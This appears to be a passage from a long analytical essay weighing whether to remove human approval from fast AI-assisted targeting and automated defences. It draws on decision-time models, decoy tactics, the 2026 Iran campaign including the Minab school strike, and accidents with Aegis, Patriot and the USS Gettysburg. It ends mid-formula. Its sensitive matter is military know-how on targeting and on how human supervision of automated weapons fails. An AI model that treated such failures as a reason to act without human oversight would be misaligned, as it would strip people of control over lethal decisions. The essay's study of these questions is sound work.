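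Hutchins rejects the slogan about machine speed, but he agrees that waiting for a person is sometimes a mistake. For alerts that are rarely false, such as an attempt to steal stored passwords, he recommends that security software immediately disconnect the computer and lock the account, because both steps can be undone but "you can't un-ransom a network". This automatic containment removes a human approval, but it needs only a rule that somebody approved beforehand, not generative AI. Most organisations already own products that can do it.

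Giving an AI wide authority to defend a network is a much bigger step. Computer Weekly reports that GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, has a blueprint for AI agents that would find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing people. Such an agent would have to work out where the intruder is, which systems to shut down and whether the attack is over, while keeping essential services running. An attacker's AI has an easier job because it can try something else whenever an attempt fails. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, wrote in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. Martin reports that Chismon thought autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on.

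Vendors gain if customers overlook these differences. In *Machine Speed Won*, for instance, the marketing chief of the security company Mitiga explains where its product fits. Vendors may therefore exaggerate the threat, but the British, Italian and Swiss agencies also report faster attacks and have no such product to sell.

The case for wide authority would be stronger if attackers learned to avoid the signs that trigger fixed rules. The Swiss agency says that AI agents already switch methods when defences respond. Their activity is easy to detect for now, but the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. A defender might then need judgement within seconds, which a fixed rule could not provide and nor could an engineer who was asleep.

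The hospital could let its software disconnect an office computer at two in the morning and leave the patch for the engineer. It could not as easily let the software disconnect the server that holds the patient records, because doctors may need those records before the engineer wakes up.

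## When slower decisions beat faster ones

Disconnecting an infected computer at once can be a mistake. TaoSecurity's *Brainwashed by The Cult of the Quick* advises defenders to work out how far an intruder has got, and then to contain the intrusion as fast as they can. If the intruder already controls forty of the hospital's computers, cutting off the first one leaves thirty-nine and may warn the intruder. A defender who spends an hour finding all forty and then cuts them off together could do better, although an hour is far too long if the intruder is about to lock the files. Cases like this weaken the premise that whoever decides faster wins.

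### How much time approval takes

In the earlier example of an hour-long strike, the officer's approval took five minutes, so removing it would by itself save only a twelfth of the time. In general, if approval takes up a share *s* of the cycle, removing it makes the cycle 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast, which is 1.09 times here. The five minutes change the outcome only if the targeted truck leaves between the 55th minute and the 60th, because if it leaves earlier it escapes even without the approval step, and if it stays longer it gets hit even with it.

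Approval takes up a larger share of the total time as AI shortens the other steps. According to the Brennan Center, military leaders credit Maven with greatly reducing the time needed to identify and strike targets, though many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. If approval took five minutes and everything else took another five, removing approval would make the cycle twice as fast. But software can't easily shorten some steps. For example, a Tomahawk cruise missile flies at about 900 km an hour, so it needs 40 minutes to reach a target 600 km away.

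Approval can also limit how many targets a force strikes in a day, but an army can raise that limit by adding reviewers. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the 2026 war, or about 340 a day. If one officer spent an hour on each target, the military would need about 43 officers working eight-hour shifts. Qualified analysts may be scarce, and some targets deserve much more than an hour. But even at ten hours each, the job would take about 430 people, which is not many for the US military.

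### How long to wait before acting

Accuracy usually improves with time, quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose a defender has to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. A defender who decides at once is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. After *t* seconds of watching, the chance of being right is:

accuracy = 1 − 0.5e^(−*t*/10)

This comes to 82 percent after ten seconds and 93 percent after twenty. But the aircraft may attack while the defender is still watching. If the risk of this is λ per second, the chance that it hasn't happened by time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). The defender succeeds only by being both in time and right:

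success = e^(−λ*t*) × (1 − 0.5e^(−*t*/10))

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best wait of 10 × ln(0.5 + 0.05/λ) seconds when λ is below 0.1. When λ is higher, the defender should act at once.

| Risk of being forestalled (λ) | Best wait | Success with no wait | Success after 4 seconds | Success after 17 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 per second | 17 seconds | 50% | 64% | 77% |
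| 0.05 per second | 4 seconds | 50% | 54% | 39% |
| 0.1 per second | None | 50% | 45% | 17% |

The first second of watching improves the defender's accuracy by about a tenth, from 50 percent to almost 55. If each second also carries a one-in-ten risk of being preempted, the defender gains nothing by watching.

The table also shows how much a defender should speed up when a rival does. Suppose a rival automates and raises the risk from 0.01 to 0.05 per second. A defender who still waited 17 seconds would succeed only 39 percent of the time, so advocates of matching are right that the old procedure has become dangerous. But the best response is to wait four seconds, which is slightly better than not waiting at all. A person may not be able to do anything useful in that time, however.

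In this model a wrong decision is no worse than a late one. If instead shooting the wrong aircraft does as much harm as shooting the right one does good, and being late only loses the benefit, the best wait at a risk of 0.1 per second rises from zero to about seven seconds. For a ship that will sink if it fires too late, being late is at least as harmful as being wrong, and the best wait is zero again.

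Psychologists have measured curves of roughly this shape. In a common experiment, volunteers judge something, such as whether a word was on a list, and must answer as soon as a tone sounds. Wayne Wickelgren's 1977 review reported that accuracy typically starts at chance, climbs steeply and then levels off. It levels off within a few seconds at most in these experiments, but an analyst studying a satellite photograph might keep improving for hours. The ten seconds in the formula is only an illustration.

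The consequences of mistakes matter in experiments too. Lars Chittka and colleagues reported in 2003 that bumblebees chose between artificial flowers more slowly and more accurately when a wrong choice brought a penalty rather than just no reward. When mistakes do little harm, deciding quickly can work better. In 2005 the biologist James Burns found that quick, careless bees collected nectar faster than careful ones.

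Computers also make better decisions when they have more time. The Go program AlphaGo Zero could choose a move directly from its neural network or first search through possible continuations. In 2017 its developers at DeepMind gave it a rating of 3,055 without the search and 5,185 with five seconds per move. On that scale, a player 400 points ahead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, so the version that searched would almost never lose to the one that didn't. But Go players take turns, so a player who thinks for five seconds doesn't give the opponent an extra move, whereas on a battlefield the enemy can act during those five seconds.

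### Provoking a fast response

An enemy can choose when to trigger a machine that responds quickly and predictably. Suppose an air base has 40 interceptors and fires one within a second at anything that looks like an attack drone. The enemy sends 40 cheap decoys, waits for the base to use up its interceptors, and then sends the real drones. A defence that tracked each object for 20 seconds and recognised half the decoys would still have 20 interceptors left.

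In June 1982, Israel flew decoy drones toward Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. The Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired, which revealed the batteries' positions and used up missiles. Israeli forces then destroyed most of the batteries. The crews were human, so keeping people in the loop gives little protection against decoys if they fire by reflex.

Traders who react quickly can be tricked by fake orders. In 2015 an American jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of *spoofing*, which means placing orders intending to cancel them. His program placed large orders and withdrew them within a fraction of a second. Other traders reacted to the apparent change in supply or demand, and Coscia made about $1.4 million from their reactions in under three months. A trader who waited a second before trusting a new order would have been safe from him, but faster traders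 would always have been first to trade on out-of-date prices.

Baiting is a good objection to fast, fixed responses but a weaker one to autonomy, because engineers can program a machine to hold its fire, vary its response or save interceptors for the most likely threats without asking a person. The enemy also needs cheap, convincing decoys. If the defender can't tell these from real missiles in the time available, it may have to shoot at everything, and a slower decision would not help.

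### Quick victories and long wars

A side that wins every engagement by being faster may still not get what it went to war for. Thomas Hughes argued in "The Cult of the Quick", published in *Aerospace Power Journal* in 2001, that the Pentagon's "single-minded view of speed" left it poorly prepared for the range of enemies it might meet. As TaoSecurity recounts, he drew on the strategist Edward Luttwak, who thought that quick wars with early ceasefires often settle nothing, because neither side has been decisively beaten or exhausted. TaoSecurity applies this to the American Civil War, where the Confederacy would probably have moved its capital and fought on if the Union had captured Richmond in 1861.

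However, Hughes and Luttwak were writing about quick campaigns, and a country can make fast decisions in a long war. Luttwak's point is also a poor reason to want slower wars, because many people die while the two sides exhaust each other. But it is a reason not to assume that a fast victory has achieved the war's purpose.

*The Weakness of OODA* (Cavanaugh, 2021) makes the criticism more general. Cavanaugh, a US Army officer, shares Daniels's doubt that Boyd's loop scales up from single fights to a whole war. One example is North Korea, whose government can launch an attack without persuading anyone first but still doesn't get whatever it wants. Another is Iraq, where the American-led coalition defeated the army in a 100-hour ground war in 1991, but few people would call the West's efforts there over the following three decades a success. The 1991 example is a little unfair, since the coalition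 achieved its immediate aim of freeing Kuwait. North Korea is also poor and isolated, and might do even worse if it made decisions more slowly.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle explains fast victories differently. In *Military Power* (2004), he argued that the outcome of battles since the First World War has depended heavily on how armies use their forces. Armies that disperse, hide, cover their movements with fire and keep reserves in depth can survive very lethal weapons, while other armies suffer very heavy losses. Biddle had earlier attributed the coalition's low losses in 1991 to the combination of its advanced weapons and Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions. On this account, speed would have helped the coalition much less against a well-hidden army, just as a machine's ability to fire a second after finding a tank is of little use if it can't find the tank.

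Acting sooner can also delay the result that matters. Sukman (2013), in *Strategic Speed*, proposed measuring speed by how soon a country achieves its aims. Sukman's example was President Roosevelt, who put off invading France until the Allies were strong enough to win there. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, by contrast, aid groups rushed in without coordination, and supplies piled up at airfields instead of reaching people.

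A reader of Sukman's essay replied that delay also gives an enemy time to seize ports, dig in among civilians and mine the approaches. In a war over Taiwan, an American army that arrived late might be unable to land. Sukman and the reader are each right about their own examples, because waiting helps the side whose position is improving faster. That was the Allies in 1943, and it would be China if China were consolidating its hold on the island.

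### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The American campaign against Iran used AI-assisted targeting at a very high pace, but US military leaders say people still made the final decisions. The campaign therefore tests what faster targeting can achieve, and only indirectly tests the effect of removing human approval.

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Iranian state media said 168 people died, most of them children, and other counts are slightly higher. President Trump blamed Iran without giving evidence. But the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of an American-type Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, according to ProPublica. An initial US military inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release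 findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

Most accounts of the cause involve old information. Middle East Eye relays a New York Times report that officers at US Central Command had set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who didn't compare them with older pictures would have had little reason to doubt the area was military. It was unclear whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

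In September a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in Lamerd. Central Command denied responsibility for the Lamerd strike. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the school building was "the intended point of impact". If so, the missile didn't stray from the compound next door. That leaves open whether the people who chose the building knew it was a school, and whether software had suggested it.

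The Pentagon's findings might answer those questions, but it had not released them by mid-September. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence. So the public evidence neither establishes that AI picked the school nor rules out that it played a part. Software could have passed on the old record, or the number of targets could have left reviewers too little time. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab to American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. Both happened before the Pentagon used large language models in targeting.

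Whatever part AI played, the enemy's reaction time can't have been a reason to rush the check of the school. The building could not move, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began, so officers could have compared the photographs weeks earlier without giving up surprise. In the model's terms, the risk of being forestalled was close to zero, so a long wait would have done almost no harm. But it would have helped only if someone had used the time to look for newer information, because another hour with the same old record would have led an officer to the same conclusion.

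Minab doesn't show human approval working well either. Witnesses told Congress in September that approval may not ensure control when AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An advocate of autonomy could ask what purpose approval served if it didn't stop this strike.

It is harder to say what the pace achieved. The White House count includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, and destroying air defences presumably made the skies safer for American pilots. But those figures only count what the United States hit, and Steckler judged that the faster targeting did not bring strategic success. Nearly seven months after the first strikes, the Associated Press article in The Korea Times still described the conflict as ongoing. Iran's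 government was still in power, and the UN mission accused it of using the death penalty more. The war is evidence that striking targets faster is not enough to win. It is not evidence that speed did harm overall, because a slower campaign might have achieved no more.

### Machines that are both faster and more accurate

The best reply to this is that AI can improve speed and accuracy together. Suppose a machine learns ten times as fast as the defender in the model, so that its accuracy after *t* seconds is 1 − 0.5e^(−*t*). When the risk of being forestalled is 0.1 per second, the defender succeeds at most 50 percent of the time. Even the machine does better by waiting than by acting at once, and with its best wait of 1.7 seconds it succeeds 77 percent of the time. If such a machine exists for a given task, a defender who insists on deciding alone gives up accuracy.

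Waiting for a human decision can be better when the machine is faster but less accurate. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. In bad conditions, such as poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. Even if Maven answers instantly, the analyst is the better choice as long as the chance that a rival acts first during the extra time is less than 29 percent, because 71 percent of 84 is about 60. If that risk is 1 percent per second, the analyst has about 34 seconds, and if it is 10 percent per second, about three.

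AI has improved greatly since those data appeared, and a system that gave instant answers and was right 90 percent of the time would beat the analyst on both speed and accuracy. But it would have to be that accurate against an enemy trying to fool it. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer quoted by Air Force Times, said automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Average accuracy in tests on uncovered vehicles in good weather would be a poor guide to accuracy in that kind of fighting.

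Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, expects autonomous weapons to work best at high altitude, on the open ocean and in orderly airspace, where there is little to confuse them. He doubts they can replace a person's judgement in close ground combat. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos commanded a platoon of US Army Rangers and authorised it to fire after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy. The platoon fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he would use it only to inform the officer's decision.

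AI might have helped in Minab in the same way. The Decoder describes a proposal for software that would automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Such a check could take seconds and catch errors that hurried analysts miss, so it would make targeting faster and more accurate. The military would not have to give up human approval, and because buildings don't move, an officer would have time to look at a new photograph of a flagged school before deciding whether to approve a strike.

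## How human supervision of fast automated weapons has worked in practice

The crew of a warship or missile battery under attack may not have another minute to check a target, whereas the officers who approved the strike on the school in Minab could have taken another day. Armed forces have often dealt with this by keeping a person "on the loop", which means the weapon can fire without approval but the person can veto the shot. The argument's third premise is that this veto is too slow. Crews have operated supervised weapons since the 1980s, but in most of the weapons' worst accidents a person seems to have ordered the shot.

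### What the supervisor sees and can do

A Patriot crew in a control station watches screens that show each object on the radar and the computer's classification of it, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

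On an Aegis ship, the captain and senior officers watch large shared screens while other sailors read out details from their own consoles. The captain can approve rules in advance for what the system should engage, and choose whether it fires automatically at an object that fits those rules or only when ordered. The Phalanx gun has its own radar and assesses objects mainly by their speed and course, and it cannot distinguish friendly objects from hostile ones.

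| Weapon | If each shot needs approval | If the weapon fires automatically | Time to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot | An operator authorises the shot | An operator can halt the shot or abort the missile in flight | About a minute in one case in 2003 |
| Aegis | An officer orders the shot | The crew can order the system to hold fire | Under five minutes for an aircraft in 1988, and 90 seconds or less for a missile skimming the waves |
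| Phalanx | The gun recommends firing and an operator presses a button | An operator can order it to hold fire | A few seconds |

Nobody can check much in a few seconds, so the important human decision about a Phalanx is when to switch it to automatic. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the cloud. No sailor could have judged the target and stopped the gun in time, and a few rounds hit the Missouri, though they killed nobody.

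Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, calls its automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" because it gives the crew few ways to influence an engagement. Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would have been at that altitude during a nuclear war, but many fly in the lower airspace that Patriot covers.

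### USS Vincennes, 1988

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired, and 37 sailors died. The Navy then made clear to captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait to be shot at before they fired.

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

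Soon after the airliner took off, a sailor reported an identification signal that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner wasn't sending that signal. The sailor's equipment did not follow the airliner automatically, so it may have picked up another aircraft near the airport. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room disputed that it was an F-14. The airliner kept approaching and did not answer the ship's warnings. When it was about 15 nautical miles away, the crew, whose altitude reports had been correct until then, began reporting that it was descending, as an attacker might. In fact it was climbing. Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports.

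Because Rogers ordered the shot, the case shows human approval failing under a severe time limit. It does not test a veto over automatic fire. The Aegis data were accurate, so an advocate of autonomy can fairly point out that a computer comparing two altitudes would have detected that the aircraft was climbing.

That might not have saved the airliner. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude error had been decisive. He thought Rogers had to treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile when it kept approaching during a battle and ignored warnings. If the Navy had programmed the ship to follow that rule, it would have shot down the airliner by itself.

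Crowe concluded that nobody aboard was culpable and that Iran bore the main responsibility. His judgement warrants some caution because his first public account was badly mistaken. He had said the aircraft was diving outside its normal air corridor, but the investigation found it was climbing inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

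### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and, by mistake, two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life.

On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both people aboard. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery's crew had permission to fire at such missiles in self-defence. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have changed its classification if they had waited. The inquiry describes the crew launching the missile, while Hawley traces both shootdowns to the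 Army's faith in automatic mode, so it isn't clear that the battery fired by itself.

Commanders then wanted another check before any shot, so they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that a battery in automatic mode would then fire at once. There was no missile, and the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot.

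The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer because, in its view, he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging him in hindsight. In any case, the precaution failed because the officer used it without understanding what the machine would do next.

The Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, then forbade them to fire without its specific permission. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, so the order in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". No more missiles came, so the order did no harm, but against an enemy with more missiles it could have been disastrous, as the third premise suggests. The order also shows a kind of human control that doesn't depend on split-second reactions, because it kept the batteries from making a third bad shot after nobody had stopped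 the first two.

Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in two of its eleven engagements, which is the 18 percent error rate given in Hawley (2007), *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for roughly every 20,000 flights. Both rates are correct, and the job was hard because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. A system that recognised friendly flights correctly 99.99 percent of the time would still produce about four false targets over 41,000 flights. With only nine real missiles, almost a third of its alarms would be false, and a crew that trusted every alarm would fire on about four friendly aircraft.

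The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for this war, and it recommended giving operators more control. Better equipment would have helped as well as better supervision, because the board also found that the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very badly, as it had in many exercises, and that batteries could be nearly cut off from other radars.

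### Hawley on crews, and Bode and Watts on control

*Automation bias* is unwarranted reliance on an automated system. People affected by it watch less carefully and tend to do what the machine recommends. Hawley found that the Army had encouraged this bias in its Patriot crews. They learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question", and they practised routines more than judgement. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot seemed to have done well, the Army reduced its crews' training and experience levels.

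Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The crew is officially on the loop, but nobody is really deciding whether the machine is right. Training may not fully solve this, because people are bad at watching a screen for hours in case something rare happens. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

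Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, where a crew that interfered too much could be overwhelmed. Elsewhere he wants crews who have learned from difficult cases when to doubt the machine, so he does not conclude that an army loses nothing by removing supervisors whose role is a formality. The Army began teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that it had not made the training much longer. Similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script.

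In *Meaning-less Human Control*, their 2021 study of air defence systems, the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued that decades of automation had gradually turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors, who often lacked the time or understanding to question a target. They said governments had come to accept this as normal without openly deciding how much control was enough. Hawley's experience supports them. American policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody clearly defined it, and in his view it could amount to little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

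Bode and Watts explain well how a human veto can become meaningless even if no one abolishes it. But accidents are a skewed sample of what supervisors do, because when a crew correctly refuses to fire, there is no accident to investigate. The Vincennes is also an awkward example of declining human control, because its officers were making the decisions and misread accurate data.

Navy practice once looked like a good answer to the Army's problems. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre described Aegis crews who adjusted the automation to each situation and treated it as a way to carry out the captain's intentions. Someone also had to turn a physical key before the ship could fire a live missile. Hawley counts aircraft carrier flight decks and nuclear submarines among organisations that stay wary even when nothing has gone wrong, and says Patriot units were not. He adds that the Army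 often moved Patriot operators to other jobs before they became proficient.

### Two ships in the Red Sea

The US Navy's automated defences had many successes against the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that attacked shipping in the Red Sea. US destroyers and aircraft shot down at least 68 drones and 19 anti-ship missiles between October 2023 and the end of January 2024, according to a count by TWZ. One destroyer, USS Carney, shot down at least 38 of them.

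The closest call came on 30 January 2024, when USS Gravely's Phalanx gun stopped a missile. Early reports did not explain how the missile had got past the ship's longer-range defences, or whether the gun was in automatic mode. Even if a sailor pressed the button to fire, there was hardly time to do more than accept the gun's recommendation.

Eleven months later the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at jets from its own carrier, the USS Harry S. Truman. American aircraft had attacked Houthi targets on the evening of 21 December, and the Houthis responded with drones and missiles earlier than the crew expected. The data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft failed from about six until just after nine GMT, according to Air Force Times. The cruiser's system for identifying friendly aircraft also had a fault. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over while the jets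 were returning and did not know about this fault.

Sailors on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. They labelled two returning F/A-18s as unknown, then mistook them for anti-ship missiles. Between 11:25 and 11:26 the ship fired a missile at each. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile hit. The second jet's pilot sped up, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The Gettysburg targeted a third jet but did not fire.

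The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet. After someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," the officer on watch for the carrier group gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. Investigators also found that people on the cruiser had ignored or not heard calls to cease fire, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser fired its second missile within about a minute of the first, so an order that took almost five minutes could not have prevented it.

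The Navy published its findings in December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little training together, poor cohesion and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that sailors did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The investigation found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. The Navy had already removed him from command in January.

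As on the Vincennes, a captain hurriedly decided to fire. This time faulty equipment had given him bad information, and an automatic system relying on the same equipment could have made the same mistake. The captain had other evidence that the jets were friendly, but his team did not help him put it together. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and found that the identification problem affected other ships too.

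The cases of these two ships weaken the contrast between the Army and the Navy. A service can let its officers adjust an automated system carefully and still send out a tired or poorly integrated crew who don't know that part of the system is broken.

### The F-15Es lost over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The US regional command's announcement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". Many people took this to mean a ground battery, perhaps a Patriot. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* drew a lesson about AI from the incident.

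Within two days, the Wall Street Journal reported that the pilot of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three F-15Es. Air & Space Forces Magazine had a similar report from people familiar with the matter, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). The damage seemed to fit these reports. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) could not confirm the Journal's report, but argues that the survival of all six people suggests small missiles fired from behind.

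The US military does not appear to have published a final inquiry. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still attributes the losses only to friendly fire. If the early reports are right, a pilot made the mistake three times, so the case offers little evidence about supervising automated weapons. It would still be another reason not to assume that a person deciding under attack will be more accurate than a machine.

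American forces have since made another mistake of this kind. An F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to the military's preliminary assessment, quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). It is not yet known whether the other aircraft hit the F-16, or what part automation played.

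### Why there is no overall success rate

These cases can't establish how often supervised weapons work, partly because people disagree about what counts as success. An interceptor can explode near a missile, or break it up, without destroying the warhead. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army claimed that Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Iraqi Scud missiles. It later lowered its estimates to 79 percent over Saudi Arabia and 40 percent over Israel. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) reports that congressional auditors put the share at 9 percent and the Israeli military at 2 percent. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the technical arguments in nearly 60 pages.

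The 2003 figures are better, but they leave out threats that Patriot never engaged. According to *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, objected that Patriots could not cope with Iraqi cruise missiles flying close to the ground. Those missiles are not among the eleven engagements. She also pointed out that the ballistic missiles Patriot did hit were slower and easier targets than the Scuds of 1991.

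To judge supervision, a researcher would also need to know what mode each weapon was in when it fired, how many shots people stopped, and how many of those they were right to stop. Armed forces rarely publish this. They investigate a lost jet at length, but usually give a successful interception one line in a press release. Counting only the accidents would make supervised weapons look much worse than they are. It would be just as misleading to credit automation with every interception, because a person may have approved the shot in many of them.

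### What makes a veto real

A useful supervisor has to stop bad shots without stopping too many good ones. Blocking every Patriot shot in 2003 would have saved both aircraft shot down by mistake but let through nine missiles. Deciding each shot by coin toss would, on average, have saved one aircraft and let through four or five missiles. Whether a supervisor does better than a coin toss depends on time, information, training and permission to refuse.

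The supervisor has to notice the problem, judge it and get an order through before the weapon takes effect. Nobody could do that when a Phalanx is firing at a missile a mile away, so the third premise is right in that case. A Patriot crew has somewhat longer because it can abort an interceptor in flight, but on 2 April nobody did. Other duties also take up time. While Rogers was trying to identify the aircraft, he was also directing a gun battle, and at one point his ship turned so sharply that it heeled over.

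The captain also needed better information. Crowe recommended that the Navy look at ways to show on the ship's large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that the captain would not have to depend on a spoken report. Supervisors can't correct a machine's classification if they have no other information. In 2003, close contact with a second radar that detected no missile could have shown the battery that its track was false. Supervisors also need to know when equipment is broken, and the new shift on the Gettysburg did not know.

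Training has to include cases in which the machine is wrong. If every alarm in an exercise signals a real missile, the crew will learn to press the button quickly and will probably do the same when an alarm is false. Hawley warns that simulators have limits because the extreme situations in which human intervention matters most are hard to rehearse.

Whether supervisors feel free to refuse to fire depends partly on what happens to people afterwards. The Navy reprimanded the captain of the Stark, who had not fired, while Rogers later received a medal for his period in command of the Vincennes. A captain who compared the two cases could reasonably conclude that shooting was safer for his career. More recent cases suggest the opposite, since the Gettysburg's captain lost his command after firing at his own side. But a supervisor who holds fire for good reasons will sometimes be wrong, and people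 may die as a result. If the service punishes every such mistake, its supervisors will learn to let the machine fire.

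## Weighing losses to a rival against failures of one's own machines

Whether an unsure supervisor should let the machine fire depends on which mistake would be worse. Hegseth's general answer in the Department of War memorandum was that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", but he estimated neither risk. He also told officials to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war" and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not imposed by statute.

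The argument's fourth premise applies the same comparison to machines that fire without approval. The comparison can favor either keeping or removing human approval, depending on how many alarms are real and how bad each kind of mistake is.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a fleet's defences raise 100 alarms, of which 50 are real attacks and 50 are airliners that the computer has misidentified as attackers. If an officer has to approve every shot, the delay lets half of the real attacks succeed, and each of those sinks a ship and kills 300 sailors. But the officer also recognises 80 percent of the airliners and holds fire. Each airliner carries 290 people, the number killed on Iran Air Flight 655. With approval required, the fleet therefore loses 25 ships and 7,500 sailors but spares 40 airliners and 11,600 people, so it should keep the officer. If 70 of the 100 alarms were real attacks, requiring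 approval would lead to 10,500 deaths and prevent 6,960, so automatic fire would be better.

In general, let *h* be the share of alarms that are real, *q* the share of real attacks that succeed because of human delay, and *M* the loss from each. Let *r* be the share of false alarms that a person would catch, and *F* the loss from a false engagement. Automatic response is better when

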